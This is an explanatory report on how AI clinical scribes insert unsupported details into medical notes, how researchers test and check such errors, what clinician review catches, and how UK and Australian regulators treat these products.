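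The number of errors varied a lot between summaries, and with only 20 summaries per model, part of the improvement could be chance. The result also doesn't show what deletion alone would do, because the researchers replaced some of the marked text and edited the summaries by hand. If a program only deleted text and left broken sentences like "is a -year-old male" in the training data, a model might learn to write them.

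GPT-4 benefited less from the cleaning. With no examples, it made about as many errors as it did with cleaned examples and missed slightly fewer key facts. Both models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. It suggests that cleaning matters most for a model that learns its style from the notes being cleaned.

In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) argued for rewriting unsupported sentences. They used records from a Boston hospital, where doctors had summarized each patient's stay. An automatic test classified 59% of the summary sentences as unsupported by the patient's other notes. Developers often discard unsupported examples before training, but doing so here would have removed most of the material.

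Adams and colleagues used software to corrupt supported sentences with plausible but unsupported details, then trained a model to recover the originals. This model rewrote the sentences that had failed the test. Systems trained on the rewritten summaries produced more accurate, informative and fluent text than those trained on the original or filtered summaries, according to both automatic scores and human evaluators.

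Adams and colleagues' main example shows the risk of this approach. The original sentence described a woman with a cough who received two cough medicines that weren't in her other notes. The rewrite keeps the cough, drops the medicines and adds that she was on BiPAP, a machine that helps a patient breathe through a mask, when she arrived on the ward. But according to the notes printed beside it, the emergency department had taken her off BiPAP before the transfer, and she spent the night on ordinary oxygen. Adams and colleagues label the rewrite as supported, but it seems to replace an unsupported statement with one that contradicts the notes.

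Newer models can also add details when they rewrite. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), language models turned patients' accounts into clinical prose. For the two longer kinds of account, 34% of the rewrites gave an age that the patient hadn't given, typically off by eight years. Between 19% and 29% contained a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that wasn't in the account. Depending on the model, 5% to 39% of rewrites contained invented details, so anyone who has a model rewrite unsupported text needs to check the result against the transcript again.

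Clinicians' corrections of AI drafts are another possible source of training data, and they cost less than annotation. But a deletion doesn't show why the clinician made it. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) warns that clinicians also delete text for redundancy, style, or legal reasons. A model trained to treat every deleted sentence as unsupported would learn to avoid some true, well-sourced statements.

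### What happens when the text stays in

Unsupported text left in a note can spread. Hospitals increasingly use language models to summarize patients' records, which now include notes that other models drafted. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested what happens to an unsupported diagnosis in such a record.

The researchers started with the records of 300 hospital stays. For each patient, they chose a diagnosis that the record didn't contain, and a language model worked it into one passage as an unresolved possibility. A second version of the record had the same passage reworded without the diagnosis. Another model then summarized both versions. If the diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the version that contained it, the researchers counted it as passed on.

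The main summarizing model repeated 24.6% of the diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do, a difference that could be due to chance. Among five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. The two models that wrote the most accurate summaries of the unaltered records repeated the most diagnoses, which may be because a model that reports a record faithfully is more likely to include content that shouldn't be there.

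Standard quality scores differed little between summaries of altered and unaltered records. Of 70 comparisons, only two showed a difference that was unlikely to be due to chance, and both differences were small. A hospital that monitored only overall quality could miss a new diagnosis in up to a quarter of its summaries.

A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses were unsupported, because some of the others were reasonable for that patient. Seven of the 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had chosen half the pairs because a diagnosis had reached the summary, so seven out of 14 doesn't show how often this happens in general.

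The records date from before language models wrote clinical notes, and the inserted diagnoses mostly used formal billing terms that clinicians seldom write. The researchers also tested only summarizing models that they could run on their own computers, which excludes the strongest commercial systems. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to current hospitals, but every model tested repeated some of the inserted diagnoses in its summaries.

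### Hedging, "not stated" and asking the doctor

An editor has three options besides deleting an unsupported line or leaving it in. The table applies them to the invented shoulder visit. In this example, the draft also includes the doctor's reason for the scan, which the doctor never said aloud.

| Line in the draft | Delete | Hedge | Write "not stated" | Ask the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure 128/76, which nobody measured | Removes a false reading | Still implies a reading | Doesn't show whether anyone measured it | Establishes that nobody did |
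| Neck supple, not tender, after a silent examination | Loses a true finding | Makes a true finding sound doubtful | Loses the finding but shows the gap | The doctor confirms it |
| Scan to look for a rotator cuff tear | Leaves an order with no reason | Still attributes a suspicion to the doctor | Shows that the reason is missing | The doctor confirms or corrects it |

Hedging is the right correction when the draft states as certain something the doctor was unsure about. "I think you've got a little contusion" supports "probable contusion", and deleting the diagnosis would lose something the doctor said. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of learning from clinicians' edits, requires the corrected text to adopt the clinician's level of certainty, for example when the AI summary states that a patient had sepsis but the clinician's version describes treatment for possible sepsis.

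An invented diagnosis is still unsupported when the note calls it "possible". The ACI-BENCH annotators marked the reason for the shoulder MRI even though it described the tear as "possible". In Liu and colleagues' experiment, every inserted diagnosis was hedged, and the summarizing models almost always kept the hedge. At most 0.6% of the summaries stated the diagnosis as confirmed. However, even a possible diagnosis can lead a doctor to order tests.

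**Writing "not stated"** tells the reader that information is missing without filling the gap. Fox and colleagues found that scribes invented names and dates instead of flagging them as unknown, but didn't count how often the scribes did flag an unknown. The wording has to be exact, because "Neck: no findings stated" describes the transcript, while "neck not examined" would be a new unsupported claim, and a false one in the shoulder visit.

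Too many "not stated" lines would make a note tedious to read, though they might affect software less. In another part of their study, Liu and colleagues padded records with template language that contained no facts about the patient, and this had little effect on the resulting summaries. Padding of the same length made from AI-written summaries of earlier notes did reduce the quality of the resulting summaries. Nobody in these studies tested "not stated" lines.

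**Asking the doctor** is the only option that can recover an examination or a reason the doctor didn't mention aloud. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a system that reads the transcript and draft, then asks the clinician the one question that would most improve the note. It can also choose not to ask. Its instructions forbid it to introduce drug names, test names or values that appear in neither the transcript nor the draft.

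That system looks for facts missing from the draft, so it would not ask about a blood pressure that the draft already contains. Its rule also allows it to repeat a name that appears only in the draft. A question about unsupported text should leave out the invented detail. A doctor can easily say yes to "Is the scan for a rotator cuff tear?" but has to supply a reason when asked "What is the scan for?"

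*FactsR* (Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Corti that lists facts during the visit, so a clinician can correct the list before the software writes the note. Removing a fact from the list doesn't leave a broken sentence, because the note hasn't been written yet.

Hansen and colleagues simulated the clinician with existing clinician-written notes for 57 mock consultations. They first removed listed facts that weren't in the clinician's note, an average of 6.3 per consultation. The share of the generated note that matched the clinician's note rose from 87.8% to 94.6%, and the generated note covered no less of the clinician's note than before. They then added an average of 4.1 items that the list had lacked, and coverage rose from 82.1% to 93.1%.

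These gains are partly circular because the same notes supplied both the corrections and the scores. A real clinician, busy with the patient, might also miss items on the list. After the simulated clinician added facts nobody had said aloud, the share of the note that matched the transcript fell from 94.6% to 91.4%. Annotators checking such a note would therefore need the doctor's answers as well as the transcript.

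## Catching unsupported text before the note is signed

A program can compare a draft note with its transcript before the doctor signs it. Annotators make the same comparison, but checking every note would take them far too long.

### How an automatic checker works

A typical checker first has a language model split the note into claims. It then retrieves the parts of the transcript most likely to be relevant to each claim. An LLM judge compares the claim with those parts, labels it as supported or unsupported, and may add a short explanation. The checker can then highlight the unsupported claims for the doctor or return the draft to the model that wrote it.

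Retrieval usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the program can find them quickly. VeriFact, built by Chung and colleagues, breaks a patient's whole hospital record into short facts, stores an embedding for each, and fetches up to 50 facts for every claim it checks. Its agreement with clinicians rose as it fetched more facts and was still rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware could handle. If the program doesn't fetch the one fact that supports a claim, the claim will look unsupported.

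A visit transcript is much shorter than a hospital record, so a judge can read all of it, as in the Optum system described earlier. Some other checkers use no judge and accept a claim if its embedding is close enough to something in the transcript. This takes little compute, but it may miss contradictions, because "numbness in the right hand" and "no numbness in the right hand" differ by one word.

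### Deleting a fact from the conversation

Researchers can't easily test a checker against clinicians' labels, because clinicians often disagree about which claims are unsupported. In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem with a method called Leave-N-Out, which changes the transcript but not the note.

The Amazon researchers started with ACI-BENCH. A language model listed the facts in each note and selected N of them. It then rewrote the transcript to remove every mention of those facts while keeping the conversation natural. In one example, the patient no longer mentions knee pain, but the note still records it. Medical scribes checked all 570 edited transcripts and corrected 428 lines, an average of 0.75 per transcript.

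The selected facts are now unsupported by design. Because they were part of the note from the start, they read like the rest of it, and a checker can't find them by looking for odd wording.

BN and colleagues then measured how closely each checker's score correlated with the number of facts removed, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They also tested the checkers on "natural" errors, which clinical scribes had marked in notes written by four language models.

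| Method | Removed facts | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE, an existing general-purpose detector | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Ask a model to count the unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Ask a model to list them, then count the list | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| List the facts in note and transcript, then have a model match them | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| List the facts in both, then match them by embedding (BioBERT) | 0.42 | 0.37 |
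| List the facts in the note, then have a model check the full transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 |

FENICE did best on the removed facts and worst on the natural errors, so a good score on planted errors doesn't guarantee that a checker will work on real drafts. Listing the facts on both sides worked fairly well in both tests. Using the full transcript made the results worse, although BN and colleagues had expected it to help because a list of facts can lose context. They suggest that short lists give the model less to search through. The scores for natural errors are rough, with standard deviations of up to 0.11.

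Even the best correlations are weak. With a correlation of 0.43, the number of removed facts explains less than a fifth of the variation in a checker's score. Some of the remaining variation may not come from checker errors, because the audit in the previous section showed that the original ACI-BENCH notes already contained unsupported statements. If a checker correctly counted those too, its score would match the number of removed facts less closely.

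The natural errors also included any statement the scribes labeled as an inference, so a checker that accepted reasonable inferences would lose points on this test even if many clinicians agreed with it.

### Comparing a flawed note with a clean one

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used a different test, pairing each flawed note with the same note without the flaw. In 202 pairs, the flawed note had something added or altered. In another 293, it lacked a fact that the transcript established. Eight versions of an LLM judge assessed every note separately, and the researchers calculated how often the flawed note got the worse result, counting ties as half.

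The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where random guessing would score 0.5. Judges from a second model family had the same weakness, scoring about 0.95 and 0.96 on additions and alterations but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. This is probably because a judge can check an added statement against the transcript, while an omission leaves no statement in the note to check. If such a judge finds no problems, that is some evidence that the note contains no invented text, but hardly any evidence that it is complete.

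Composo, the lead author's company, uses one of the judges in its own business. That judge scored 0.886 on additions and alterations and 0.518 on omissions, so the finding doesn't make the company's product look good. The researchers turned off the judges' extended reasoning to match the cost and speed limits of everyday use, and the judges might do better with it on.

In practice, a checker sees one note and has no error-free version to compare it with. The researchers tested their best judge this way on 300 short clinical texts that physicians had labeled. It flagged 51.3% of the texts with an error and 10% of those without one. At those rates, if 150 of 1,000 notes contained an error, the judge would flag 77 of them, along with 85 of the 850 correct notes. More than half of its flags would be false alarms, and doctors who saw many false alarms might start to ignore the flags. The judge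 might do better with a transcript, since these texts had none and it had to recognize medically wrong statements without a source to check.

Single notes with omissions were even harder to detect. The best judge that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of them and 6.5% of the clean notes, so it barely distinguished between the two. The researchers got better results when they reversed the usual procedure and had the program list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. One version found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A cheaper version, which did everything in one request, found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

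A checker can also score very well because its test is easy. In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to judge each sentence of a note's assessment and plan. It picked the correct reference note over versions with planted errors 98.8% of the time. But the researchers created those versions in the same way as the training examples, which averaged nearly five errors each, so the model could miss several and still choose correctly. It picked the note that physicians preferred from three candidates only 56.2% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

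### Agreement with clinicians on hospital summaries

In summaries written by a language model, VeriFact's labels matched the clinicians' final labels for up to 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. These were the best results from the many settings Chung and colleagues tried on the same summaries, so a hospital using the system on new text might see somewhat lower agreement.

They compare these results with the agreement between pairs of clinicians, which was 84.7% for sentences and 88.5% for claims, and suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task. The comparison favors the software because VeriFact's labels are compared with the majority's verdict, while each clinician's labels are compared with another individual's. If two clinicians accept a claim and a third rejects it, only one of the three pairs agrees, although two of the three people match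 the majority.

If nearly all the disagreements were two against one, the average clinician would have matched the majority on about 92% of sentences and about 94% of claims. VeriFact's agreement with the majority was about the same for sentences but well below that for claims, at 88.8%. These estimates slightly overstate the clinicians' agreement, because each clinician's own vote counted toward the majority.

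Overall agreement is also a weak measure of how well VeriFact detects invented text, because most of the claims in these summaries were supported. In a published example, VeriFact accepted 27 of 30 claims. If all 30 verdicts were correct, a program that accepted every claim would have scored 90%. One of the best-performing versions labeled no sentence in these summaries "not addressed". VeriFact tended to use "not supported" instead, so it could flag an invented statement but not reliably distinguish it from a contradiction.

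VeriFact did less well on summaries written by doctors, who had used information that wasn't in the record. Agreement was only about 79% even when the researchers merged the two negative labels. They warn that accuracy could also fall if a clinician edits a draft before the software checks it. This is a reason to check an ambient scribe's draft before the doctor edits it. If the doctor has already added examination findings that weren't spoken aloud, a checker with only the transcript will flag them as unsupported.

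### Checking and rewriting in a loop

Fatehi and colleagues at Optum combined a checker with automatic rewriting. A small model that runs on one desktop computer drafted notes from 250 synthetic conversations, and a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged them. If a note failed, the small model received a list of the problems and rewrote the note. At first, the rewrites often damaged parts that had been fine, for example by copying the plan into the assessment. The researchers therefore had the program keep every section without a flagged problem unchanged.

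On the first attempt, 26.8% of the small model's drafts passed. With up to five attempts, 83.2% did, and the number of critical unsupported claims fell from 26 to 6. The pass rate of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, rose from 74.8% to 98.4% with up to three attempts.

The same checker found the problems and decided whether the new draft had fixed them, so these figures measure how well the rewriting satisfied that checker. An outside comparison gave mixed results. Among the 183 notes that needed more than one draft, 176 ended up with a higher completeness score, but 165 became less similar to their reference notes. The notes that passed were still more similar to their reference notes than the ones that failed, which is some evidence that the checker detects real differences in quality.

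Checking cost far more than drafting. With GPT-4.1, a finished note cost about 12 cents, 91% of which went to the judge. A note took a median of about one minute with GPT-4.1 and nearly three with the small model, which is a long wait for a doctor who wants to sign before the next patient comes in.

Another idea is to have several copies of a model check each other. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared single models with groups of three or more copies. One of its three tasks was to flag unsupported spans in hospital discharge summaries and explain each flag. The best single model reached an F1 of 0.415 against medical experts' marks. The best group reached 0.497, so even its marks differed a good deal from the experts'.

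Working in groups didn't reliably make the models' explanations more accurate. Across the three tasks, the researchers made 36 comparisons of how often the explanations contained unsupported or incorrect statements. Twelve showed a clear difference, and in eight of those the group did worse. All four improvements came from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Each group consisted of copies of the same model, so they may have tended to make the same mistakes. A doctor who relies on a checker's explanation could therefore be misled even when the flag is correct.

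### What clinicians catch when they review a draft

The final check is the clinician's own review. The closest thing to a controlled test of that review used replies to patients' messages instead of visit notes. For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed those errors before "sending" the replies.

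According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to deal with the errors adequately. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* points out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as incorrect statements, so they didn't share the software's weakness in detecting omissions.

Clinicians might catch more errors in notes than in messages because they have just seen the patient and can remember the visit, or fewer because notes are usually longer and an invented normal finding can look like any other line. The physicians in the study knew that no real patient would receive their replies, so they may have been less careful than usual, or more careful because researchers were watching.

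Review can work well for some errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, while fabricated statements from a language model usually read smoothly. They also cite a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

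None of these studies measured how many unsupported statements remain in notes that clinicians have signed after real visits. Taylor and colleagues' pilot produced 7,545 AI-drafted notes, but the physicians evaluated only 356 (4.7%). The error rates apply to the drafts and don't show what the physicians corrected before signing.

According to the law firm Gluckstein's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, Ontario's auditor general found that doctors didn't have to confirm in the scribe software that they had checked a note. Requiring confirmation would make it clearer who is responsible, but a doctor could still confirm without reading the note.

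A hospital could measure how well doctors' review works by keeping a sample of recordings and comparing each one with the draft and the signed note. The comparison would show which unsupported statements the doctor removed, which remained, and whether the doctor had added anything. The recordings would not include examination findings the doctor didn't say aloud, so researchers would need to ask the doctor about those soon after the visit. Planting errors in real patients' drafts would make the results easier to score, but any error the doctor missed could harm a patient.

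### Invented drug use in a patient's letter

Sometimes the patient is the first to notice an error. Cockburn (2026) reported one such case for Australia's ABC on 13 August, in *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated*. Rebecca Green had agreed to let her urologist use AI to transcribe her first appointment. After surgery for kidney stones in March, she read a letter from the urologist to her family doctor that said she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms (taking very small amounts) and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney.

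Green said she had never taken mushrooms. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use could affect her case, according to *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026). The urologist apologized and corrected the letter but couldn't determine exactly how the statement got there, though she thought it came from an error in dictation or transcription.

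Whether an automatic checker would have caught the error depends on where it arose. If the drafting model added the reference to mushrooms, nothing in the transcript would support it and a checker could flag the claim. If speech recognition misheard something as a reference to mushrooms, the claim would match the transcript and the checker would probably accept it. The urologist was better placed to catch either kind of error, because the letter used the drug to explain a medical problem she was treating.

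Correcting the letter also required deleting both the drug and the suggested cause of the bleeding, which depended on the drug. Green told the ABC that a proper review before the letter went out could have caught the mistake, and she worried that other patients might miss similar ones.

### What regulators ask of clinicians

British rules rely heavily on the clinician's review. Under MHRA guidance published on 29 July 2026, software that only transcribes or summarizes a visit for a clinician to check is not a medical device. In one example, software that does count as a device saves its notes to the patient's record without review and also orders tests by itself. The example combines the two features, so it doesn't show whether skipping the review alone would make software a device.

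The MHRA describes hallucination as a well-known behavior of this technology and expects manufacturers to reduce the risk through product design before they turn to warnings, which it considers the weakest form of protection. An automatic checker would be one such design measure. A checker that only flags possible problems for the clinician to accept or reject would probably not itself count as a medical device, since the guidance classifies reminders about potentially missing data as administrative.

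Doctors and patient advocates criticized the decision, arguing that it leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. The Royal College of Physicians was also concerned, and pointed out that suppliers previously had to register their scribes as low-risk medical devices to join the NHS's list. A month after the MHRA's guidance, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England had found both drug name and diagnosis errors. Twenty-seven scribes were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device.

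Australia draws a similar line, and some products may already have crossed it. According to Information Age, a TGA review published in July 2025 found that some scribes proposed diagnoses or treatments and were "potentially being supplied in breach of the Act". *‘Little oversight’: Officials air AI scribe worries* (Attwooll, 2026) reported that the TGA was still reviewing the products a year later, and that newly released government documents recorded unease about the lack of oversight.

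NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells health organizations to make sure users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. It also asks them to train staff, audit their clinical documentation regularly and collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. Suppliers on the national registry certify their own products, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

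Those audits could show how much unsupported text gets past the clinician, but only if the auditors can compare the signed notes with recordings or transcripts. The guidance doesn't set a period for keeping these records, but it lists retention among the questions that organizations can ask their suppliers.
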